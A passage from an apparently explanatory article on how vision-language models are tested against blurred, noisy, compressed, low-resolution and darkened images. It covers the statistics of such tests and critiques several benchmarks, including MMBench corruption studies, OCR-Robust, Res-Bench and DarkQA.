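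The ratio becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B has a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and its average relative corruption error there is −6.8%, so corrupting the images seems to help. That is an improvement of about half a point, or two to three questions out of 532. On MMBench, where the visual gain is 48.2 points, the same half point would be 1%. Saxena and colleagues take the negative figure as confirmation that the model relies very little on the images in MMMU-Pro. The small visual gain already shows this, and the negative sign could easily be due to chance. All 133 comparisons use the same clean score, so bad luck on three questions in that one run would make corruption look helpful on average.

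Like retention, the ratio does not reflect how good the model is to begin with. Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3.5-8B have almost the same average relative corruption error on MMBench (6.4% and 6.5%), but InternVL3.5-8B makes about a fifth fewer errors on altered images, as measured by mCE.

The blind baseline also depends on how the tester withholds the image. Saxena and colleagues remove it completely. Some models may refuse to answer without an image but guess when they get a black rectangle. Because a refusal counts as wrong, removing the image would lower the baseline for these models and make the visual gain look larger than it is.

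### Is the drop larger than chance?

Any test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different drop. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. Because the tester uses each item twice, once clean and once corrupted, the right way to calculate the standard error is from the change in each item's result.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about clean photographs and then the same questions about blurred copies. It gets 70 questions right on the clean photographs and wrong on the blurred ones, and 20 the other way round. The results for the other 910 don't change. The drop is 50 questions, or 5 points. Write b for the 70, c for the 20 and n for the 1,000. Then

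standard error of the drop = √( b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n ) ÷ n = √87.5 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.94 points

A tester who ignores the pairing treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. If they are 90% and 85%, their separate standard errors are 0.95 and 1.13 points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95² + 1.13²) ≈ 1.5 points

The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 3.2 to 6.8 points with the pairing and from 2.1 to 7.9 without it. The unpaired method would need about 2,500 questions to produce an interval as narrow as the paired one.

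Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation for comparing two models, and the same mathematics applies to one model under two conditions. A question that is hard on the clean image is usually hard on the blurred one too. Subtracting the two results item by item removes this shared difficulty, so it no longer adds to the uncertainty.

For a simple test of whether a drop is real, testers often use McNemar's test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it in this form:

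χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

In the example this is 49² ÷ 90 ≈ 26.7, far above 3.84, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 12 questions had gone from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the result would be 0.45, and the drop of 0.4 points could easily be chance. The formula leaves out questions whose result stayed the same, because they don't show the direction of the effect.

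These calculations require independent items, but the items in corruption tests often aren't independent. If a tester blurs 200 photographs at five severity levels each, the resulting 1,000 images come from only 200 independent photographs. Asking several questions about the same picture causes the same problem. Miller found that accounting for groups of related items nearly doubled the standard error on a set of maths questions translated into several languages and tripled it on a set of reading questions that shared passages. A simple solution is to average the changes for each photograph and treat each photograph as one item.

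Scores also vary because many language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger when comparing models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that a test could detect was about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

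A tester can check for prediction noise by running the model twice on the clean images. If 15 answers change from right to wrong between the two runs and 15 change from wrong to right, quite a few of the 70 and 20 changes in the example may not be due to blur.

Developers can also set a model to give the same answer every time. Saxena and colleagues did this for their main results and also fixed the random part of each corruption. These settings make a result repeatable, but another 869 questions from MMBench could still give a different one. Saxena and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that, because of these settings, the patterns they found reflect the models' real behaviour rather than sampling variation.

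### Answers that change in both directions

The separate counts, 70 answers that went wrong and 20 that went right, are also useful. A drop of 5 points could come from 50 answers going wrong and none going right, or from 250 going wrong and 200 going right. A model with the second pattern would be much less predictable, even though the accuracy figures would be identical.

Saxena and colleagues calculate the percentage of answers that go from right to wrong and the percentage that go from wrong to right. At the highest severity level on MMBench, these averaged 6.3% and 1.8%. On MMMU-Pro they averaged 4.5% and 2.8%, so the net drop was less than two points even though more than 7% of the answers had changed between right and wrong.

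*Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Bench-C, a test built around such changes. It has 849 multiple-choice questions, each with 95 corrupted versions of its image. The paper uses "destructive robustness" for a model's resistance to damage on questions it first got right, and "corrective robustness" for its improvement on questions it first got wrong. Under corruption, Idefics3-Llama3 improved on the questions it had first got wrong but was among the weaker models on those it had first got right. Sui and colleagues conclude that its answers were unstable and that some were correct by accident.

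Bench-C also tracks changes in confidence, that is, the probability a model gives to its chosen option. Suppose a model picks the right answer with a confidence of 90% on a clean image and 50% on a blurred one. Its accuracy has not changed, but it is closer to making a mistake. For each answer, Sui and colleagues calculate an error C, the distance between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. In this example C rises from 0.1 to 0.5. They also calculate S, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for none. They then combine the changes in the two, ΔC and ΔS, into the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS):

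RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊[−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊[−ΔC]₊

Here [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises a model that becomes more certain while its error grows, and the third penalises one that becomes less certain while its error shrinks. In the example, the model becomes less certain as its error grows, so neither penalty applies and the RAS is −0.4.

Sui and colleagues stress that RAS and the change in accuracy can disagree. Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy of their 13 models but ranked third on RAS, while mPLUG-Owl3 lost the third least and ranked first on RAS. But no model's rank differed by more than two places between the two measures, and the rank correlation is about 0.96. RAS therefore adds little when choosing between models, but it is more useful for finding individual answers that are about to fail.

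The error C is also flawed, because it can reward overconfidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its average C is 0.48. If it always reported 100% confidence, its average C would be a lower (better) 0.40. To compute C, a tester also needs the probability of each answer option, which providers of closed models do not always reveal.

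The drops on Bench-C, from 4.0 to 11.5 points, exaggerate the loss a user would typically see. Sui and colleagues chose the questions partly because three small models kept changing their answers to them under corruption, and they gave extra weight to the questions whose answers changed most. This makes it easier to tell models apart.

### Worst-case measures

An average over many corruptions can hide a large drop under one of them. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the worst-case drop, which is the largest drop among their 133 settings, and the severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings under which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. On MMBench, InternVL3.5-4B loses that much under 13 of the 133 settings, or 9.8%.

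Cheng and colleagues measure the drop on OCR-Robust with worst-case retention, which is the lowest accuracy under any of their 15 settings divided by the clean accuracy. On charts, tables and diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has a higher clean accuracy than Gemini-3-Flash (78.2% against 71.5%) but a lower worst-case retention (62.4% against 86.0%). In their worst settings, Qwen therefore gets about 49% right and Gemini about 62%.

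They also combine three figures into one index, with each as a fraction of 1:

Corruption Robustness Index = ∛( clean accuracy × average retention × worst-case retention )

Gemini-3-Flash gets 0.845 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 0.758. A model's index can fall when its clean accuracy improves, because both kinds of retention have clean accuracy in the denominator. If no retention exceeds 100%, the expression under the root simplifies to average corrupted accuracy × worst corrupted accuracy ÷ clean accuracy. For example, a model with 70% clean accuracy that averages 60% on corrupted images and gets 50% at worst has an index of 0.754. If its clean accuracy rises to 80% and nothing else changes, the index falls to 0.721.

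Another problem with all worst-case figures is that they tend to overstate the real worst case, because the largest of many noisy measurements has probably been inflated by chance. Suppose a model truly loses 3 points under every setting, and each measured drop has a standard error of 1.5 points. With 15 independent settings, the largest measured drop will be about 5.6 points on average, and with 133 it will be about 6.9. The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of questions, so a tester should not compare worst-case figures from tests of different sizes.

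This matters more when the drop is small. The standard error on MMMU-Pro is about 1.2 points, estimated from the shares of answers that changed at high severity. If the settings were independent, a model with no real loss would still show a worst-case drop of about 3 points. The settings share the same questions, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it could still account for a good part of Molmo2-8B's 5.6-point drop on MMMU-Pro. Luck is unlikely to explain Gemma-3-12B's 32.1-point drop on MMBench, because its second-worst corruption lowers its score by only 23.4 points and the worst one is the same for all nine models in the main comparison.

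One way to remove most of the bias is to split the questions in half, find the worst setting on the first half, and report the drop under that setting on the second.

### Curves and thresholds

Averaging over severity levels also hides where a model begins to fail. Suppose one model scores 80, 78, 75, 70 and 47% at five increasing levels of blur, and another scores 74, 72, 70, 68 and 66%. Both average 70%. The first is better for a user whose pictures are never worse than level four, but the second is much safer for a user whose pictures sometimes reach level five. A plot of accuracy against severity shows the difference.

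The reliability of such curves depends on the severity levels, which the test's designer chooses. Level three of one corruption may not be as bad as level three of another. When selecting their corruptions, Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting each one until a program that estimates visible difference gave the same value for all of them. Even then, a level that looks worse to people can be easier for a model. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues found that accuracy rose from one severity level to the next at least once in 30% of the combinations of model and corruption.

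Noise in speech has a natural scale, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Hearing researchers often summarise the curve of accuracy against SNR by the speech reception threshold, which is the SNR at which a listener understands half of the words. A tester can do the same for a speech recogniser. If the recogniser gets 60% of the words right at −3 dB and 35% at −6 dB, a straight line between the two points crosses 50% at −4.2 dB. A recogniser whose threshold is 3 dB lower can still get half of the words right with about twice as much noise power.

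The threshold avoids very easy recordings, where everyone is right, and hopeless ones, where everyone is wrong. But few people would use a recogniser that misses every second word, and the threshold does not show how quickly accuracy recovers as the noise fades. Suppose the share of correct words follows an S-shaped curve:

share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (SNR − threshold)))

Here k is the steepness. Two recognisers with a threshold of −4 dB and steepnesses of 1 and 0.5 reach 90% at about −1.8 dB and +0.4 dB. The threshold applies to only one type of noise, and counting correct words ignores extra words the recogniser inserts. A tester can avoid some of these problems by reporting the SNR at which the word error rate reaches the highest level the user would accept.

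### Comparing models with people

A model's performance may drop because it failed to use information in the input, or because the degradation removed that information. To estimate how much information is left, testers can give people the same degraded inputs. Suppose a model reads 95% of clean road signs correctly and 60% of blurred ones, and people read 85% of the blurred ones. At least 25 of the 35 points the model lost were recoverable, because people scored 25 points higher on the same blurred signs. The blur may have removed the information needed to recover the other 10, or people may have missed it too.

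Comparing models with people helps to interpret a drop in accuracy. Taori and colleagues cite a study in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a perfect classifier should not lose much accuracy between the two. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a comparison in which people recognised noisy and blurred pictures better than neural networks did, even after the networks had trained on such pictures.

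Models can be more accurate than people, however. The upper limit is the accuracy of the best possible guess from the data in the file, and human accuracy can be well below it. If a program darkens a photograph until its brightness values run from 0 to 10 on a scale of 255, the photograph looks almost black on a screen, but a model receives the numbers and can still use the difference between a 4 and a 7. Software blur also often leaves traces of the original in the numbers, and another program can partly reverse it. On LibriSpeech test-clean, the best speech recognisers had already surpassed human accuracy by 2021.

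The human score also depends on the people and the conditions. Someone who doesn't know the difference between a Norfolk terrier and a Norwich terrier will confuse them even in a perfect photograph. A tester should measure people on the clean inputs too, so that mistakes caused by a lack of knowledge aren't blamed on the degradation. People also do better when they can replay a recording than when they hear it once, and when they can zoom in and brighten a picture than when they see it for a second. Removing every item that people can't make out also removes the cases where a model might do better than they do.

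## How much do models lose on blurred, noisy and distorted images?

Current vision-language models lose little accuracy under most alterations researchers have tried. Saxena and colleagues ran nine models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and the models lost an average of 0.7 points at low severity, 1.9 at middle severity and about 4.5 at high severity. But a few alterations reduce accuracy far more, by up to 34 points, and they aren't always the ones that look worst. Some of the large losses also depend on how the program made the altered images.

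### Building the altered images

A digital image is a grid of numbers, with one number per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour image. The numbers usually run from 0 for black to 255 for full brightness. Every artificial alteration is a calculation on this grid.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixel and its neighbours. The grid of weights is the kernel:

new value at (i, j) = sum over offsets (u, v) of w(u, v) × old value at (i + u, j + v)

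The weights w add up to 1, so the picture keeps its overall brightness. If each pixel becomes the plain average of itself and its two neighbours, a row that crosses a sharp edge, such as 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255, turns into 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255, and the edge is now a ramp. The same averaging can erase a fine pattern completely. A row that repeats 255, 0, 0 becomes 85 everywhere, exactly like a plain grey surface.

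The shape of the kernel determines the type of blur. In Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance along a bell curve. Defocus blur uses a disc, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a small disc. Motion blur uses a line. Zoom blur averages several copies of the picture at slightly different magnifications. Glass blur moves pixels short distances at random and smooths the result, so the picture looks as if it were seen through frosted glass.

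Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve around zero to every pixel. Saxena and colleagues use standard deviations of 2, 6 and 10% of the brightness range, or about 5, 15 and 26 steps out of 255. Impulse noise replaces a few pixels with extreme values. Salt-and-pepper noise is the black-and-white form, and in the same test it replaces 1, 4 and 8% of the pixels.

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, strengths of 37 and 12 become 40 and 10. With a step of 50, they become 50 and 0, so the weaker pattern disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which is why heavily compressed pictures show square blocks and ripples around edges.

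Resampling recalculates the picture on a grid with a different number of pixels. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels and loses detail. Enlarging fills in values between the existing pixels, which adds no information and loses very little. Pixelation shrinks the picture, then enlarges it by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned such calculations into a standard test with 15 corruptions in four groups:

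| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph in the ImageNet validation set has 75 altered versions. Some corruptions have a random part, such as the pattern of the fog, which differs for each photograph.

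Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle other types. Researchers who need altered images during development can use four extra corruptions, one per group.

ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet depended on the type of corruption, a pattern that also appears in newer models. On clean images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet. Under brightness changes it made 57% as many, so the newer network kept nearly all of its advantage. It made 85% as many under elastic transformation and 89% as many under glass blur.

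### Controls

A black rectangle placed at random may cover the road sign in one version of a picture and a patch of sky in another. If each model gets different random numbers, some of the difference between their scores is luck. Saxena and colleagues therefore calculate the random generator's starting number, the seed, from the picture's position in the test set. All models then receive the same altered picture, but different pictures get different noise. This still gives only one random draw per picture, and a more careful test would repeat the run with several seeds.

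The correct answer must also be recoverable from the altered picture. Cheng and colleagues left pixelation out of OCR-Robust, their test of models on questions about text, charts and diagrams, because even a moderate amount made the characters unrecognisable. Ideally, testers would check that the answer is still recoverable by asking people to answer from the altered pictures, but neither team reports a human score on them.

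Some of the alterations that Saxena and colleagues apply to images can change the correct answer to a question. Mirroring a picture can change which object is on the left, and turning it into a negative can change the colour of a car. The stored answers stay the same, so a model that describes the altered picture correctly can be marked wrong. Mirroring lowered scores on MMBench by 6.9 points, turning the picture upside down by 10.3, and turning it into a negative by 10.1. Real failures probably account for part of these drops, but the test can't show how much.

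A program can also add a second corruption by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images also have slight compression artefacts. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by saving their images as lossless PNGs and keeping the original dimensions.

Resizing can weaken a corruption as well as add one. Suppose a tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 26 to a picture 1,024 pixels wide, and the model then shrinks the picture to 256 pixels. Each new pixel averages 16 old ones, which reduces the noise by a factor of √16 = 4, to about 6.5. Shrinking a large picture also weakens blur, because a smear of 15 pixels covers 5% of the width of a 300-pixel picture but only 0.5% of a 3,000-pixel one. A good precaution is to resize and save the clean pictures in the same way, so that the corruption is the only difference.

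### Losses on general questions about images

Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open models, that is, models anyone can download, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their main comparison covers nine of them, on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from the university-level MMMU-Pro. The test has 49 alterations. Seven are simply on or off, and 42 come at three severity levels, which makes 133 settings. These are the average losses on MMBench for some of them (a few combine the figures for each model family):

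| Alteration | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Enlarging six times | 30.7 points |
| Strong elastic transformation | 25.3 points |
| Strong zoom blur | 11.7 points |
| Strong pixelation | 9.4 points |
| Strong shot noise | 8.5 points |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 points |
| Darkening to a tenth of the brightness | 1.6 points |

Losses this large are unusual. Testing nine models on 42 graded alterations at the high severity level gave 378 results. The model lost no more than 3 points in 207 of them and more than 10 in 38. JPEG compression at quality 20, which is clearly visible to a person, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points and the InternVL models' by 0.6.

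Saxena and colleagues describe the models as strong on meaning but fragile on spatial structure, because they cope with changes in colour and brightness but not with changes that move or resample pixels. This description fits some model families better than others. Strong shot noise moves no pixels, but it lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 12.9 points and the InternVL models' by 12.4, in both cases more than mild glass blur did. The Qwen and Molmo models lost only 5 to 6 points with the same noise.

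Sixfold enlargement lowered scores the most for all nine models, by 26.3 to 33.9 points, but this result is the hardest in the table to interpret. An enlarged picture still contains everything in the original, so such a large loss is odd. Low resolution is an unlikely cause, because shrinking the picture to 15% of its size lowered scores by only 5 to 10 points. The paper does not explain what happens to the picture after it is enlarged. If the program crops it to its original dimensions, only 1/36 of the scene remains, and many of the questions would be impossible to answer. The losses at milder settings would also fit this explanation. Cropping after a 1.5-fold enlargement would leave 44% of the scene, and the loss there was about 3 points. Cropping after a threefold enlargement would leave 11%, and the loss was about 16 points. Until someone checks the code, the 34-point loss is weak evidence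 that models can't handle resampling.

More reasoning before the answer did not reduce the losses. Averaged over all settings, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about 2.5 points on MMBench when it answered directly and 3.2 when prompted to think step by step. The version trained to reason at length lost 3.0. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoning version scored much higher than the ordinary one on clean images (50.0% against 35.2%) but also lost more on average (3.8 points against about half a point). One would expect this pattern if the ordinary model made little use of the images.

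For the version of their paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Saxena and colleagues extended the test to 15 models, including OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4-mini. The headline losses stayed the same, at about 8 points for mild glass blur and up to 34 for the worst settings.

### Does a worse-looking image cause more errors?

The nine models lost about five times as much accuracy on photographs with mild glass blur as on photographs at a tenth of their normal brightness, although the darkened ones look far worse to a person. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe an alteration looks only weakly predicts how difficult it is for a model.

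The sample is large enough for this comparison. Judging from the shares of answers that changed, the standard error of one model's loss on 869 questions is about 1.2 points for glass blur and 0.9 for darkening. The difference of 6.5 points is more than four times the combined error. Luck can account for only a small part of glass blur's large effect. Glass blur was the worst of 42 mild settings, and the largest of many measured losses tends to be an overestimate, but it caused the largest loss for eight of the nine models and the second largest for the other, and it also lowered scores on MMMU-Pro by 5.5 points.

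The average loss of 1.6 points from darkening is less certain, because the paper also reports that the three Qwen models lost 3.99 points on average under the same setting. The other six models would have to lose an average of 0.4 points for both figures to be right. Even 3.99 points is well below the 6.96 that the Qwen models lost to mild glass blur.

The severity levels are a bigger problem, because Saxena and colleagues chose the strengths themselves and nobody measured how bad the pictures look. For glass blur, the order seems to be wrong. The Qwen models lost 6.96 points at the low level, 5.59 at the middle one and 4.10 at the high one, and the InternVL models' losses also shrank as the level rose. The only setting listed for glass blur is the width of the smoothing. If the program scrambles the pixels equally at all three levels, stronger smoothing partly hides the scrambling, and the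 "low" level is the roughest.

Across the whole test, severity predicts difficulty fairly well on MMBench. The average loss is about six times as large at the high level as at the low one, and the rank correlation between level and loss averages 0.71, where 1 would mean that the loss always grew with severity. On MMMU-Pro the correlation averages only 0.34, and the loss shrank from one level to the next in 56% of cases, compared with the 83% expected if the three losses came in random order. Chance affects the MMMU-Pro results more because the images contribute so little to the scores.

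Better evidence for the claim comes from a pilot study for OCR-Robust. Cheng and colleagues tuned 18 alterations so that a program for estimating visible difference gave them all the same four values. They then tested six models on 100 questions about text in images and calculated the average share of clean accuracy that the models lost:

| Alteration | Average share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
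| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur | 45% |
| Elastic transformation | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Gaussian noise | 12% |
| Darkening | 6% |
| Fog | 4% |
| Frost | 2% |

Alterations that the program rates as equally visible differed in their effect by a factor of more than 20, so for reading text, at least, the type of damage matters far more than how visible it is. The program is a neural network that only approximates human judgement, and 100 questions from one dataset are too few to distinguish the effect of fog from that of frost, but neither weakness can explain such a large difference.

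How bad an image looks to a person is probably a poor guide to how much a model loses, because people judge the overall appearance and a question may depend on a few pixels. Fog can spoil the look of an entire receipt but leave the decimal point in place, while a slight blur can erase the point even though the receipt still looks fine. Darkening multiplies every pixel by the same factor, so the pattern survives apart from rounding, and a network can compensate. Training probably also helps with dark and compressed photographs, which are common on the web, while photographs with scrambled pixels are rare.

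Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur and elastic transformation hurt vision-language models because of how the models are designed. Most of these models cut an image into small square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. The two distortions rearrange the pixels in a patch, so the result may no longer resemble anything from training. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis. Patches can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-50 doesn't use them, and its advantage over AlexNet also shrank most under these two distortions.

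### Text, charts and tables

OCR-Robust has 812 questions in two groups. The first has 482 questions on documents, receipts, street scenes with text, handwriting, screenshots and written maths problems. The second has 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 systems under glass blur, motion blur, elastic transformation, snow and colour shift, each at three strengths. Colour shift moves the red, green and blue parts of the picture apart by a few pixels.

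| System | Average retention, documents | Average retention, charts | Worst-case retention, documents | Worst-case retention, charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 98.6% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 87.6% | 79.9% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 96.1% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 62.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 93.3% | 94.1% | 79.4% | 65.0% |

Under the most harmful setting, the systems keep an average of 82.6% of their clean accuracy on the document group and 67.6% on the chart group. The share is lower on charts for 17 of the 18 systems. The exception is the two-step system with GPT-5.1, whose clean accuracy on charts was already low.

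Cheng and colleagues conclude that charts and tables are substantially more fragile than documents, but the difference is much smaller on average than in the worst case. The 18 systems keep an average of about 94% of their clean accuracy on documents and 91% on charts. A large part of the worst-case gap comes from colour shift. At its highest strength, several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on charts. Unlike receipts, charts often use colour to connect a line to its name in the legend. Image size may also contribute, because distortion strengths are set in pixels. A five-pixel shift can make every digit on a small chart appear double but be invisible on a large scan.

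None of these percentages is a typical loss. Cheng and colleagues chose the five alterations partly because these hurt performance most in the pilot study and separated the models best, and left out mild ones such as fog and frost. However, GPT-5.4 could answer about 17% of the questions without any image, often because the question contained all the numbers, and such questions raise measured retention.

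Among the closed models, the more accurate model did not always keep a larger share of its accuracy. On the document group, GPT-5.1 kept 98.6% of its clean accuracy, compared with 91.1% for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 scored 14 points higher on the clean images and about 8 points higher on the altered ones. In a small additional trial on the same group, GPT-5.4 kept 91.7%.

Step-by-step reasoning helped more on charts than on MMBench. Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to reason raised its clean score on charts from 49.4% to 76.1%, but lowered its worst-case retention from 63.2% to 59.4%. Cheng and colleagues stress that reasoning does not prevent worst-case failures, but a user would still be much better off with it, because in the worst setting the model answered about 45% of the questions correctly with reasoning and 31% without.

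Real photographs often have several faults at once, so Cheng and colleagues also applied alterations in pairs, though only to GPT-5.1, at medium strength and on the document group. Pixelation and snow together lowered the score by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate losses. Colour shift and snow together lowered it by 9.2 points, close to the sum. Other pairs lowered it by less than the sum. With 482 questions and such small separate losses, most of these ratios are rough. The model's score on unaltered images was 60.6% in the main test and 61.6% in this one, a difference as large as some of the losses. Because adding up the separate losses can be badly wrong, a tester interested in blurred photographs taken in snow should test the combination.

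### Resolution

In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how small an image can get before models stop understanding it. They took 1,200 questions about large images and shrank each image to 12 sizes, with the longer side ranging from 1,344 to 112 pixels. They removed questions that two strong models could both answer without the image, so the scores depend more on vision than MMMU-Pro scores do. The eight models they tested are now fairly old.

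| Longer side | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 42.0% | 42.3% | 36.2% |
| 224 pixels | 48.2% | 47.4% | 44.5% |
| 448 pixels | 57.1% | 51.0% | 53.2% |
| 896 pixels | 59.6% | 54.8% | 59.8% |
| 1,344 pixels | 59.5% | 56.7% | 59.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only 2.4 points when the longer side of the images was cut from 1,344 pixels to 448, which left a ninth as many pixels. Below 448 pixels, the losses grew quickly.

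Image size matters much more for some tasks than for others, which the average doesn't show. For questions about the general content of a picture, a straight line fitted to all the models' results rises only from 72% at the smallest size to 74% at the largest. For reading text, it rises from 30% to 76%. The true curve for text is closer to a step, because results are very poor until the letters are large enough, then improve quickly and level off. A tester who measures only whether a model recognises a street scene could therefore conclude that thumbnails are good enough, even when they are too small for the model to read the street's name.

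Li and colleagues also report widespread instability, which they measure by adding up the absolute changes in accuracy from each image size to the next. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest total, 29.9 points, so it counts as the least stable model. But 23.7 of those points are its net improvement from the smallest images to the largest, so the measure mostly penalises it for doing better on larger images. The rest comes from two dips, of 2.1 and 1.0 points, and the rises that offset them. On 1,200 questions, dips of this size could be partly chance.

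Low resolution can reduce accuracy both because the image contains less detail and because the model divides it into fewer pieces. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues added a blank border to 448-pixel images, enlarging them to 896 pixels without adding detail. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.3%. Enlarging the images with a program that invents plausible detail gave 55.8%, and the real 896-pixel images gave 59.8%. The program therefore recovered less than half of the loss, and much of that gain may have come from the larger size alone. With 224-pixel images, however, the border hardly helped, while the program raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

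### Can a worse image give a better answer?

Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* that degrading an image can raise a model's score. They added Gaussian noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images in several standard tests and ran three small vision-language models on them. On MathVista, a set of maths questions about figures, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 23.3% with clean images and between 24.1% and 24.8% with degraded ones. LLaVA-v1.6 rose from 26.5% to 30.7% in fog, the largest gain on that test.

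To explain this, Xing and colleagues looked at which parts of the image influenced LLaVA-v1.5's answers. On a set of science questions, degrading the image generally concentrated the influence in fewer places, and they suggest that degradation helps the model ignore irrelevant detail. However, the influence could also be concentrated in the wrong places, and the evidence that it was in the relevant ones is mainly an example picture.

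The gains of about one point on MathVista are small enough to be chance, and the model was getting more than three quarters of the questions wrong anyway. The 4.2-point gain in fog is harder to attribute to chance, although it is the best of 15 results on that test. The strongest of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did not improve under any of the five degradations on any of the tests. Its MathVista score fell most in snow, from 61.6% to 52.9%, and did not change in fog. There is little evidence that degradation helps newer models either. Saxena and colleagues found a few mild alterations that raised the average score of their nine models, but by less than half a point, and they treat these gains as possible noise.

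On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, defocus blur lowered LLaVA-v1.6's score from 63.8% to 51.5% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B's from 77.9% to 54.2%.

Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the degraded images with restoration programs before giving them to the models, but report that this often failed. Some of these results look like software faults. After restoration, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored exactly 0% on the science questions with images under all five degradations, which is worse than random guessing on multiple-choice questions. The TextVQA results are more believable. A deblurring program raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on motion-blurred photographs from 61.4% to 70.3%, recovering more than half of the points lost to the blur. For defocus blur, the same approach gave 53.9%, slightly worse than no repair.

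## How well do vision models work in low light?

Saxena and colleagues tested nine models on photographs darkened to a tenth of their normal brightness, and scores fell by only 1.6 points on average. But the photographs were taken in good light, so they had much less noise than photographs taken in a dark room. In tests that simulate this noise, scores fall further, and some models do no better than guessing on the darkest images. Footage recorded at night is scarcer, and in the one test that allows a direct comparison, it lowered scores less than simulated darkness did.

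### Why darkness is more than dimness

For a pixel that collects S electrons on average, photon noise is about √S. In imaging, SNR often means the average signal divided by the size of the noise, not a ratio of powers. With photon noise alone,

SNR = S ÷ √S = √S

If each photon frees one electron, reducing the light from 10,000 photons to 100 reduces the SNR from 100 to 10.

Read noise, which comes from the camera's circuits, does not shrink when the light does. If its typical size is r electrons, then

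SNR = S ÷ √(S + r²)

With read noise of r = 5 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is about 100 at 10,000 electrons, 8.9 at 100 and 0.7 at 4. Below r² = 25 electrons, read noise exceeds photon noise, and as the light dims further, the SNR falls almost in proportion to it. Cutting the light to a quarter halves the SNR of a bright pixel but reduces that of a very dark pixel by nearly three quarters.

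A model can average out some of the noise over neighbouring pixels, but this loses fine detail. It may therefore still recognise a bed in an image that is too noisy for it to read the label on a medicine bottle.

### Simulating a dark photograph

Photographers measure exposure in stops, and each stop down halves the light. Four stops down leaves a sixteenth. A program can't simulate this by dividing the pixel values by 16, because an image file does not store amounts of light. It stores gamma-encoded values, which reserve more of the available numbers for dark tones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relation is roughly

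stored value = light^(1/2.2)

To darken a pixel with a stored value of 0.5 by four stops, a program converts the value to linear light (0.5^2.2 ≈ 0.218), divides by 16 (≈ 0.0136) and encodes the result again (0.0136^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.14). Dividing the stored value directly by 16 would give 0.03, a reduction of almost nine stops. "A tenth of the brightness" means 3.3 stops if the program divides the light by ten and 7.3 if it divides the stored value, so a tester should state which was divided.

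Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, apply this method to 3,911 views of 52 three-dimensional indoor scenes. They darken each view to five levels. The pixel values below follow from the formula, on the usual scale of 0 to 255:

| Level | Stops down | Light left | White (255) becomes | Mid-grey (128) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 | 68 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 | 19 |
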